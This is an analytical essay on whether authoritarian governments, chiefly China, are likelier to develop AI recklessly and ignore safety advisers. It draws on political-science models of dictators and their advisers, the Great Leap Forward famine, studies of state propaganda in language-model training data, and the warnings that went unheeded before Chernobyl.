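# Whether authoritarian governments are more likely to develop AI recklessly and ignore safety advisers

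## The claim and what would count as evidence

Some analysts argue that authoritarian governments are more likely than democracies to cause a disaster with artificial intelligence (AI). They are mainly concerned with China, since Chinese and American companies build most of the world's leading systems. They argue that a government that censors news of accidents and punishes people who report trouble will develop a dangerous technology without the tests its own engineers would advise. Sceptics reply that China has been more willing than the United States to regulate AI, and that American companies have usually built the most powerful systems first. The answer matters for policy because a wide American lead makes everyone safer if the claim is true, but rushing to secure that lead may be the larger danger if it is false.

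An authoritarian government is one that citizens cannot remove through free elections and that restricts the press, the courts and the opposition. Some are personalist regimes, in which one leader makes the main decisions instead of a party or an army. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or alter it. Nobody can recall such a release, and outsiders can remove its safeguards more easily, according to an international safety report quoted by China Daily.

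"Reckless" is harder to define. Engineers in older fields work to risk thresholds, which set how much exposure to harm a society will accept. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace these thresholds to the first risk analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War, and point out that governments have yet to agree on any for AI. Without agreed thresholds, a workable definition has to rely on the expert advice of the time. A government or company develops AI recklessly if it builds or deploys a system despite known serious risks and skips the tests or safeguards that informed experts then recommend. Safety advisers are the scientists, engineers, regulators and officials whose job includes warning decision-makers of technical danger.

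### Drexel and Kelley's argument

The strongest published statement of the case is *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Foreign Affairs by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, who both worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The essay focuses on large accidents rather than the fear that AI might wipe out humanity. Trading systems might crash a market, as algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010. A cyberattack might spread out of control, like NotPetya, which Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017 and which then infected computers worldwide. The essay also cites drug researchers who used AI to design 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in less than six hours. The flash crash and the drug research both took place in democracies.

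Drexel and Kelley write that in the United States, disasters get heavy news coverage and lawmakers respond, as Ohio's legislators did after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine in 2023. In China, the Communist Party suppresses such news and falsifies death tolls, so the public cannot press the government to learn and change. They call the result "disaster amnesia". Even scandals that did become public, such as the poisoned infant formula of 2008 and the Wenzhou train collision of 2011, led in their account to scapegoating and to reforms with little effect.

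People who seldom hear about technology going wrong tend to be optimistic about more of it. The Chinese government is also in a hurry. It wants China to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, spends tens of billions of dollars a year on that goal, and relies on AI for military modernisation and surveillance. Drexel and Kelley compare this with the haste of the Great Leap Forward, which ended in famine, and of the commercial satellite drive of the 1990s, during which a rocket struck a Chinese town. They argue that rivalry makes the haste worse, because a challenger usually accepts more risk than the incumbent it hopes to overtake.

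The last step in the essay's argument is poor crisis management. Officials hide bad news to protect their careers, which lets an accident grow into a catastrophe. The essay cites SARS and COVID-19, but its main example is the blood trade of the 1990s, in which at least one million Chinese people contracted HIV. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years, and many of them were later promoted.

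A year later, in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Drexel and Caleb Withers stated the conclusion more strongly, calling the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the subject. They gave the same reasons: forced acceleration, a record of mismanaged crises, and censorship of accidents.

Only some of these steps depend on the form of government. Censorship of accidents clearly does, and officials' fear of reporting them largely does. A challenger's appetite for risk comes from being behind, so a trailing democracy would presumably have it too. Haste depends only partly on the form of government. Drexel himself, in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), thought that either government would probably mount an effort on the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project, both American crash programmes, if it saw a large enough advantage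 within reach.

### Public optimism about AI

Optimism is the step in the argument that surveys can check. Drexel and Kelley relied on a 2022 Ipsos poll in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents, but only 35 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has newer figures from an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Across all 30, 59 percent saw more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent a year earlier. The Chinese share had risen by nine points since 2022, which implies it was in the high eighties. The share had risen by ten points in France and twelve in Germany, though from much lower levels. Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore were also among the most optimistic countries.

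People in China remain very optimistic about AI, but the polls do not show why. Drexel and Kelley themselves mention a rival explanation, that China climbed out of poverty while its technology advanced rapidly, and people who lived through that have reason to welcome more technology. Americans may also be pessimistic because they distrust their government. Only 31 percent trust it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54 percent.

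A public opinion poll does not measure how carefully engineers test their systems. Kelley granted part of this point in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. She said that optimism about AI does not by itself necessarily make China more dangerous, and that her worry is the loose safety culture and habit of hiding disasters behind it. The argument therefore depends mainly on evidence of conduct, and opinion surveys provide little of that.

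### The reply that China regulates AI

Drexel and Kelley anticipated two objections. The first is that China is more willing than the United States to regulate AI, and they answered that many Chinese rules exist to keep companies obedient and competitive and to suppress information that threatens the regime. The second is that China lags in building the most sophisticated and therefore riskiest systems, and they answered that anyone can steal, copy or clone an advanced model and strip out its safety features. That is true, but it also means that some of the danger comes from whoever built the original model.

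Later assessments of China's AI regulation are more critical. Drexel wrote in 2025 of China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations". In *Red Lines*, another CNAS report, Remler (2026) describes Chinese AI governance as an instrument of political control. He notes that the rules of 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and developers to pass a broadly defined security assessment before offering a product to the public.

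Other analysts see more concern for safety in the same rules. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), also a Washington think tank, observed that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI since Drexel and Kelley wrote. China's nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, deals with political content, and Remler notes that it lists "challenges to existing social order" as a safety risk. But it also covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as a later Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) points out.

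The most useful evidence is whether Chinese developers test for weapons misuse and loss of control, and whether anyone stops them when the results are bad. Both sides tend to give too much weight to the motive behind a rule. A well-meant guideline can have no effect, while a licensing system designed for censorship can still make a company test its model before release.

### Three claims in one

The general claim bundles together three narrower ones, and the evidence might support one of them while refuting another.

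- **The control claim:** authoritarian governments deploy AI to watch and police their populations despite faults they know about.
- **The advice claim:** they ignore safety advisers more often than democracies do.
- **The rivalry claim:** competition between great powers raises their risk-taking more than it raises a democracy's.

Proving the control claim would require showing that officials knew of a fault and went ahead anyway. Showing that a surveillance system is oppressive or makes mistakes is not enough; Drexel and Kelley acknowledge that police facial recognition misidentifies people around the world. A government could also be careless with cameras but cautious with frontier models, particularly if it feared losing control of them.

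The claim that authoritarian governments are more likely to ignore safety advisers is about frequency, so a few cases of silenced scientists cannot settle it. In the Webster interview, Kelley said that relatively few people in China spoke out about AI's dangers and that whistleblowers there have essentially no protection. Drexel added that the influence of those who did write about safety was unclear, which falls short of showing that leaders ignored them.

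Testing the rivalry claim requires comparing how much more risk China takes when competition tightens with how much more the United States takes. Evidence of pressure on the American side is easy to find. In a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts who responded, among them former under secretaries and retired senior officers, put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The survey documents unease inside a democracy about the dangers of racing, but without a matching measure from China, it cannot show in which country rivalry increases risk-taking more.

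### Which governments are authoritarian

The standard data on forms of government come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. Typically five or more country experts score each of its indicators, such as press censorship or the fairness of elections. V-Dem sorts countries into four types. Electoral democracies hold free, fair and recurring elections with reasonable freedom of speech and association. Liberal democracies also have effective checks on the executive and a strong rule of law. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that fall short of the standard for electoral democracies. Closed autocracies do not let citizens choose their rulers through multiparty elections.

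*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes China as a closed autocracy, Russia as an electoral autocracy and the United States as an electoral democracy, after more than 50 years in which the United States counted as a liberal democracy. The US score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 (V-Dem's range is 0.51 to 0.62), and the country ranked 51st of 179. The sharpest falls were in oversight of the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that V-Dem's measures of legislative and judicial constraint reached their lowest levels in over a century. Scores for elections barely changed, partly because they are still based on the 2024 vote.

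The United States remains a democracy because voters can still remove their government. But courts, legislatures and a free press are supposed to make a democratic government consider unwelcome advice. American conduct in 2025 and 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how democracies in general treat AI, and comparing China only with the United States will understate or overstate the effect of regime type, depending on the year.

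V-Dem counts 92 autocracies, including India and Indonesia (though Indonesia is so close to the line that its classification is uncertain), but the debate about AI draws nearly all its examples from China and the Soviet Union. V-Dem's four regime classes also don't distinguish rule by one person from rule by a whole party, a difference that may matter as much for safety as the absence of free elections.

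### What a fair comparison needs

A disaster under an authoritarian government is weak evidence that such governments are more reckless unless we compare it with how a democracy acted when it had similar technology, a similar warning and as much to lose by stopping. Drexel and Kelley contrast Chinese disasters with the reforms that followed American ones, but this comparison leaves out the American warnings that nobody acted on.

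Wealth also complicates the comparison. Poor countries tend to have older equipment, fewer inspectors and weaker hospitals, whoever governs them. They often have less state capacity too, which is the practical ability to inspect a factory or enforce a rule. China in the 1990s was far poorer than the United States, so its contaminated blood supply may reflect poverty as well as party rule. China also has about 1.4 billion people, so a raw count of its disasters will look high beside almost any other country's.

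When a ruler listens to an engineer and halts a project, there is no disaster for historians to record, so a list of catastrophes leaves that warning out. The relevant measure is the share of serious warnings that a government ignored, which requires counting the warnings that worked as well. Those are especially hard to count in China, where a scientist may persuade a minister in private and leave no public trace.

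Censorship biases the evidence the other way. If a democracy had 100 serious accidents and its press reported 90, while an authoritarian state had 150 and its press reported 60, published figures would show a third fewer accidents in the authoritarian state, although it actually had 50% more. Researchers can partly correct for this with measures that are harder to censor, such as excess mortality, which counts deaths above the number expected in normal times, whatever cause officials recorded. But to make the correction, they need evidence of how many accidents a government has hidden, not only that it hides them.

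The last distinction is between causing an accident and mishandling it afterwards, which Drexel and Kelley often treat together. They write that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China", which is a claim about where accidents will begin. But much of their evidence, such as SARS, concerns how officials responded after something had gone wrong. Chernobyl, their opening example, involved both a bungled response and an accident caused by a flawed reactor and operators' errors. They concede that China's AI drive had produced no crisis when they wrote, but predict that the response to one would be calamitous. That prediction could be right even if Chinese laboratories were as careful as any others.

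*Catalyzing Crisis*, by Drexel and Withers, defines a catastrophic event as one that demands the highest levels of state response and whose effects are "initially unmanageable or mismanaged". This definition combines the accident with the government's response, so the same accident could be a catastrophe under a government that mishandles it but a lesser emergency under one that copes. China might therefore have more catastrophes, in this sense, without having more accidents.

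How much harm officials do by hiding bad news about AI depends on how much time a failure leaves to respond. A government that learns early of a spreading cyberattack can limit the damage, so an official who hides the attack does great harm. Once a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, honest reporting cannot bring them back, and preventing harm depends almost entirely on testing the model before release.

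## Why warnings may not reach a ruler, and why a ruler may still be cautious

Drexel and Kelley argue that officials in China hide bad news to protect their careers. Researchers who study dictatorships have tried to explain why officials do this, and some also think that rulers choose poor advisers. But a government preoccupied with control might handle powerful AI more carefully than a democracy would.

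### Why a ruler may prefer less able advisers

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a ruler, an adviser and an enemy who plots to overthrow the ruler. The adviser judges whether the plot is strong enough to succeed, then either stands by the ruler or joins the enemy. Competence in this model means skill at making that judgment. It helps the ruler see danger coming, but it also helps the adviser recognise when he would gain from treason. The ruler therefore faces a loyalty–competence trade-off between able subordinates who may betray him and less able ones who are safer to keep.

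Suppose, for example, that 30 of every 100 plots are strong, and that an adviser changes sides only if he thinks the plot is more likely than not to succeed. An adviser who judges plots correctly 90% of the time will think 34 of the 100 are strong: 27 of the 30 that are, and 7 of the 70 that are not. When he sees signs of a strong plot, he therefore puts its chance of success at 27 in 34, or about 79%, and betrays the ruler. An adviser who is right only 60% of the time will think 46 are strong, but only 18 of them are, so he puts the chance at about 39% and stays loyal.

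A secure ruler has less to fear from a capable adviser. If only 5 plots in 100 were strong, even the better adviser would put the chance of success at about 32% after seeing signs of a strong one, so he would stay loyal too. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, Sonin calls the theory a "toy model" and writes that rulers favour loyalty more as their hold on power weakens and as they worry more about their fate after losing it. His example is Hitler, who replaced professional commanders with old Nazi Party colleagues late in the war.

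The 2011 model is about treason, not engineering advice. A scientist who is bad at judging plots may still be good at judging whether an AI model is safe to release. The trade-off affects AI safety only if the people who decide about AI could also help overthrow the ruler, or if he fills technical posts the way he fills political ones.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, comes closer to technical work. In his model, a subordinate does a job, such as running economic policy, and chooses how loyal to be, which affects the ruler's chances of survival. If the ruler falls, his successor is more likely to hire an able subordinate than an incompetent one, so the able subordinate has less reason to defend the current ruler. Dictators in the model who care about economic results hire abler people and lose power sooner. Dictators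 hire incompetent people more often when they benefit less from competence.

A ruler might be wary of giving power to a leading AI engineer because the engineer has excellent options elsewhere. But competence matters a great deal in AI, and by Zakharov's reasoning that should make a ruler more inclined to hire able people.

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023), Egorov and Sonin extended their theory to policy decisions. A ruler who has repressed his opponents has more to lose, because he can expect the same treatment if he falls. He therefore chooses less able advisers, who are safer, and makes worse decisions as a result. Egorov and Sonin give Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward as an example. They also note exceptions. Francisco Franco brought competent reformers into Spain's government in the late 1950s, long after he took power, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because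 it badly underestimated the toll of the aftermath.

### Why able people may stay silent

Even a ruler with excellent subordinates can remain ignorant of accurate bad news if those who know it are afraid to report it. This is the information problem. The famine that resulted from China's Great Leap Forward, the crash industrialisation campaign that Mao launched in 1958, is an extreme example. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) puts rural deaths at between 16.5 million and 45 million.

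Local officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare, and by September a claim for rice in Guangdong had reached about 450 tonnes a hectare. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) found that all 22 provinces in its data exaggerated their 1958 output, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong).

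Leaders in Beijing knew that officials exaggerated, but not by how much. The vice-premier in charge of agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, lowered the reported figures and told Mao that the country had grown 425 million tonnes of grain, or 375 million at worst. The true figure was about 200 million. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the supposed surplus and cut the area sown with grain. In 1959, as the harvest fell by 15%, China exported more grain than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

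Accurate figures did exist. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them. Beijing had also closed the private grain markets, where rising prices would have revealed a shortage, and it controlled the press. Chinese officials have since had similar reasons to falsify accident figures.

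Fan and colleagues examined how each level of government handled grain to work out who knew about the famine. The central government decided how much grain each province had to send elsewhere, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to their own villages. From 1959, officials in the worst-hit provinces sold more grain back, so they evidently knew that people were starving. The central government did not ease its demands on those provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that the central leaders were largely unaware of the famine during its two worst years.

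That conclusion assumes that Beijing would have acted if it had known. Fan and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to the floods of 1954 and 1956, when the government took less grain from the affected provinces and sent some of them relief. They also cite those floods against Meng, Qian and Yared, who blame the famine on a procurement system too rigid to respond to a bad harvest. But the historian Frank Dikötter rejects the idea that Mao was uninformed, writing in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports about conditions in the countryside.

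Bernstein's account in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) fits both sets of evidence better. In late 1958 Mao condemned the overwork and hunger that the campaign was causing, and recognised that political pressure on officials was a major cause. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao purged him, revived the radical policies and began a harsh new drive against "rightists". Bernstein argues that Mao wilfully ignored what he had learned the year before.

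Officials learned from Peng's fate to keep bad news from Mao. Bernstein's 2013 review of Zhou Xun's *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a collection of archival documents, describes six cases in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao and other leaders. One party secretary in Guizhou ordered the police to withhold 100 letters. The writer of one letter, a propaganda official who had tried to tell Mao about mass starvation, ended up doing hard labour. A report on Xinyang, a prefecture where 1.05 million people died of hunger and violence, reached Mao only in October 1960 and deeply shocked him.

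Mao ignored a warning in 1959 and punished the man who gave it, which kept later warnings from reaching him. This makes it harder to measure how often authoritarian governments ignore advisers. Counting only the warnings that reached the ruler would leave out those that people were too afraid to give or pass on, and would make him look more attentive than he was.

Subordinates in democracies can also be afraid to warn their bosses. Fan and colleagues compare the famine with the American financial crisis of 2008, and say that the chief executive of Lehman Brothers fired two dissenting risk managers shortly before the bank collapsed. Employees of an AI company in a democracy also risk their jobs if they speak out, but they can usually go to a newspaper or a legislator without risking prison.

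### AI trained on censored data

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI will often reinforce an authoritarian ruler's mistakes, even if he turns to it because he distrusts his officials' account of the country. Citizens under authoritarian rule hide their opinions, censors remove complaints, and officials adjust their statistics. The output of a system trained on the resulting data will tend to show that the public is content. If the ruler acts on that output and censors whatever contradicts it, the next round of data will be even more misleading.

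Farrell and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to identify dissidents from arrest records. It will flag the groups the police already suspect, the police will arrest more of their members, and the new records will seem to prove the system right. The same can happen in a democracy, but the people affected there have some chance of forcing a correction.

The essay appeared shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and it predicts harm more than it documents it. Its main Chinese example is Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he had presented as a triumph of big data and AI. Xi later acknowledged flaws, including that officials had moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the figures. Officials cheated to meet a target, much as they did in 1958, but the example doesn't show that AI misled anyone.

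Later research has shown that state propaganda affects AI models. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) points out that Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China bans. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

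Waight and colleagues then trained a small open-weight model, Llama 2 13B, on additional news articles. After training on only 6,400 articles scripted by the state, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same topics had a weaker effect. The researchers also asked commercial models, whose training data is secret, the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons.

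A comparison of 37 countries also found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, but Solomon Messing, a co-author, found the same pattern when he repeated the main tests on newer models. Of the nine models he compared, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

These experiments measured only the tone of answers. They support the first half of the argument in *Spirals of Delusion*, that censorship gets into AI systems, but do not show whether rulers rely on those systems and make worse decisions as a result. A flattering answer about the Communist Party is also little evidence of whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. The danger to AI safety would be greater if officials used such models to summarise accident reports, because the summaries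 could leave out the same bad news that people already hesitate to write down.

### Why a ruler may be cautious

The desire for control can also make a government careful. A dictator who distrusts capable ministers has little reason to trust an AI system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. He also has more at stake personally than a democratic leader, who may lose an election if his AI policy fails. A repressive ruler who loses power may face trial and execution, and Egorov and Sonin's 2023 model is built on that fear. Xi Jinping therefore has reason to be sincere when he calls for AI to be controllable.

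China has given up some of the benefits of AI to protect political control. According to Yang, it banned ChatGPT because it feared the chatbot would open a way through the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. China's security assessments are partly a tool of censorship, but they could also stop the release of a model that fails a safety test.

An authoritarian government can also stop an industry quickly, since it does not need to win a vote and companies have little hope of defeating it in court. The end of the Great Leap Forward shows how fast such a government can change course. After Mao accepted that there was a famine, China raised its grain imports from about 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961, took less grain from the provinces and sent millions of migrant workers back to the countryside. Fan and colleagues estimate that deaths fell from 10.12 million to 2.12 million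 in a year.

Rulers also know that people lie to them, and they look for other ways to learn the truth. In late 1960 Mao sent his colleagues to investigate the provinces and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw. Farrell and colleagues mention speculation in 2013 research that China was slow to delete online complaints because its leaders learned something useful from them. A ruler can keep technical experts close for the same reason. A scientist he trusts has to persuade only him, whereas an American scientist may have to convince a president, a divided Congress and a public that also hears industry's side.

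But a ruler may not fear the same things as safety engineers. He might ban a chatbot that criticises him but overlook one that could help a terrorist, and a surveillance system that accuses innocent people does not threaten his power the way a critical chatbot does. An insecure ruler may even be unusually eager for advanced AI, because he has to choose between able and loyal human advisers, and a machine that seemed to be both would be very tempting.

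The power to halt an industry is also useless to a ruler who does not know anything is wrong. More than 14 million people died in 1959 and 1960, before the relief effort began.

### Party rule and personal rule

Both theories suggest that it matters whether a party or one person governs. China in the 1950s offers an unusually close comparison, because the same party ruled the same poor country throughout. In 1956 Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, could still oppose Mao over the pace of industrialisation. By 1958 Mao had made both confess to being too cautious, and several provincial leaders had lost their posts for it. The government had responded to floods in 1954 and 1956, but it failed to respond to a far larger food shortage in 1959. The Great Leap Forward had also reorganised farming and the grain system, so the shift to personal rule was not the only change, but it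 helps explain why nobody stopped the campaign.

In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a newer model in which the ruler's deputy is the threat to him. A ruler who is incompetent, or whose office brings great wealth, may be safest with no strong deputy. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin of Uganda, who often served as his own defence minister. A very able ruler can risk having an able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did in Turkey with İsmet İnönü, but Gehlbach considers such partnerships exceptional.

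Collective rulers can also make bad decisions. Argentina's military junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, a decision that Egorov and Sonin list among the disasters of authoritarian rule. But when senior party members can disagree with the leader, a warning has more than one way to reach the top. Under personal rule, safety depends much more on what the ruler believes, so a personalist government could be stricter about AI than any democracy or more reckless than any party committee. How far Xi has replaced party rule with his own therefore matters more for AI than the fact that China is authoritarian.

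### Predictions for AI

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty–competence trade-off | Insecure rulers put loyalists in charge of AI, at least in posts that carry political power | Independent experts hold those posts and keep them after disagreeing with the leader |
| Information problem | Engineers know of faults that senior officials learn about late or never | Developers report failed tests promptly, and the government does not punish them |
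| AI trained on censored data | Errors are worst in systems that track public opinion or dissent | Officials find and correct those errors using independent evidence |
| Control as a reason for caution | The government restricts or halts AI systems that it fears it cannot control | The government learns of a serious risk of loss of control and lets the release go ahead |

The information problem and the theory of caution conflict most clearly when a frontier model fails a safety test. If engineers are afraid to report the failure, the company may release the model while the government believes it is safe. But a government that fears losing control and has its own people in the laboratory may stop the release within days. Even a cautious government could allow a disaster if nobody told it about the failed test. Independent testing would reduce that risk if the testers could report a failure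 without fear.

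## Chernobyl and Fukushima: two reactor accidents with earlier warnings

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 and the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, in March 2011 are the two worst accidents in the history of nuclear power. The Soviet Union was a one-party state and Japan was a democracy, but engineers in both countries had warned of the danger years earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union was poorer than Japan and only the Japanese accident began with a record earthquake. But both accidents happened in the same industry, and both countries later investigated who had known what.

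### The two design faults at Chernobyl

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. In any reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. The RBMK used graphite to slow the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, and water to carry away the heat. Reactivity measures whether this chain reaction is growing or shrinking, and power rises when reactivity is above zero.

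The first fault was a positive void coefficient, meaning that reactivity rose as more of the cooling water turned to steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles "voids". In most Western reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, which sustains the reaction, so the reaction weakens as the water boils away. In the RBMK, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, graphite slowed the neutrons and stayed in place when the water boiled. Because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, more steam meant more power, which boiled more water.

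The strength of this effect mattered a great deal. Operators can control a reactor because a small share of its neutrons, less than 1%, appear seconds late. Engineers call that share beta. If reactivity rises above one beta, the reaction can grow without waiting for the late neutrons, and power multiplies very quickly. The RBMK's designers calculated that if all the cooling water turned to steam, reactivity would rise to two betas and then fall below zero, shutting the reactor down. Later calculations gave about five betas and no shutdown. These figures come from a 1991 report by a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg. It is an annex to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

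The fault also grew worse as the fuel burned, because operators removed the extra neutron absorbers that a new core contained. At Chernobyl's Unit 2, the void effect was slightly negative, at −0.38 betas, with 179 absorbers in place, but had risen to +5.3 betas by the time only 40 remained. The designers had accepted a high value to get more energy out of each load of fuel.

The second fault was in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. A 4.5-metre length of graphite hung below each of the main rods to keep water out of the space the rod left when raised. The core was 7 metres tall, so when a rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower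 core sped up while the absorbing part of the rod was only just entering at the top. Full insertion took 18 seconds, compared with two to four in other types of reactor, according to the Chernobyl plant's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*.

This was dangerous mainly when nearly all the rods were fully out. Engineers tracked the risk with a figure called the operating reactivity margin, roughly how many rods' worth of absorber remained in the core. An emergency shutdown reduced reactivity strongly with a margin of 30, but increased it for the first eight seconds with a margin of seven.

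On the night of 26 April 1986, staff at Unit 4 were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. The reactor's power dropped far below the planned level, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up. The operators withdrew control rods to compensate, until the margin was only about eight rods. At 01:23:40 one of them pressed the emergency shutdown button. The descending rods probably set off the surge, and the void effect then drove power to around 100 times the rated capacity.

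### Four warnings before the accident

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant, the first plant with RBMK reactors, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. But the following May a commission of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was in charge of the reactor's design, concluded that nobody had solved the problem of the void effect and that the reactor could not shut down fast enough to counter it. The Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific leader, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but the designers did not install one. They switched to slightly richer fuel and added local automatic controls, but the void effect still approached five betas as the fuel aged. According to the plant's history, Chernobyl's staff knew practically nothing about the Leningrad accident.

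The next warning reached the Communist Party's leadership in February 1979, when Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, sent the Central Committee a secret report on the construction of Chernobyl's second reactor (KGB, 1979). Pillars were as much as 100 millimetres out of line, and wall panels as much as 150. A deputy director had ordered workers to bury foundations whose waterproofing was damaged. In the first nine months of 1978, 170 people were injured on the site. Andropov requested no action, and the Central Committee filed it away. The report does not cover the void effect or the control rods, and it concerns a different reactor from the one that exploded, though writers often cite it as a prediction of the disaster.

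The most specific warning came from tests in late 1983, when engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's Unit 4 found that the rods added reactivity as they began to descend. On 2 February 1984 the reactor's design institute described the effect in a letter to other institutes and to several plant directors, including Viktor Brukhanov at Chernobyl. The letter, which the history website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in translation, was reassuring. In it, the institute called the effect a known phenomenon, gave its largest measured size as 0.03 betas, and noted that it disappeared when all the rods dropped together, because some of them were already partly in the core. On the night of the accident, however, almost none of the rods were already partly in the core.

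The institute proposed that operators should never withdraw more than 150 rods completely and should keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. This limit was too weak, because Unit 4 had 211 rods and the other 61 could have provided a margin equivalent to only about four rods, when the rules already required 15. Scientists at the Kurchatov Institute were more worried, and wrote that a closer study would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". Engineers had a new rod design by December 1984, but no plant had installed it by the time of the accident, and the proposed limit never entered the operating rules. Brukhanov was on the mailing list, yet the Shteynberg commission found that operators did not know their emergency shutdown could fail.

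The KGB warned about Chernobyl again in August 1984. In *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko* (1984), a department head passed on specialists' concerns to the KGB office in Pripyat, the town beside the plant. The specialists feared that a burst pipe could contaminate a wide area, because the RBMK had no protective containment building. They also described weak joints that had already ruptured at Chernobyl. Engineers at Leningrad had prevented such ruptures by fitting an extra sleeve, but the fix had evidently not spread. Turko asked for an inspection of Units 1 and 2 and a report on what the plant was doing to prevent accidents. The outcome of his request is unclear. The collection described in the Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* (2019) contains nothing dated between this letter and the accident. It does include a May 1983 memo in which the KGB had already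 called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants dangerous.

These cases fit the information problem only in part. Engineers did report bad news, and some of it reached the Central Committee, which heard about crooked pillars, though there is no sign in these documents that it heard about the rods. The ministry and the institutes knew about both design faults, but the reactor's operators did not. This suggests that secrecy between organisations did at least as much harm as fear of the leadership.

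### How much blame the operators deserved

In August 1986 Soviet scientists told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the accident resulted from an extremely unlikely series of rule violations by the operators, and did not mention the faulty rods. The IAEA's advisers had little other evidence and found the account plausible. By then, according to the plant's history, a Soviet government commission had already criticised two ministries and the regulator and identified both design faults, but the authorities published only its findings against the plant's managers. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced Brukhanov, his chief engineer and Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the test, to ten years in a labour camp.

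INSAG-7 moved much of the blame to the reactor's design. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. Nothing had prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts, for example, and the chief engineer had authorised staff to switch off the emergency cooling system. The IAEA advisers called it "reprehensible" that the rod fault had gone uncorrected for so long. They also found that Chernobyl's staff did not know the causes of the Leningrad accident because Soviet operating organisations did not exchange such information. They attributed the disaster to a weak safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including its designers and regulators.

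But they still considered the operators' actions "most ill judged". The operators had let the margin fall too low, and when they could not reach the planned power for the test, they changed the plan on the spot instead of stopping.

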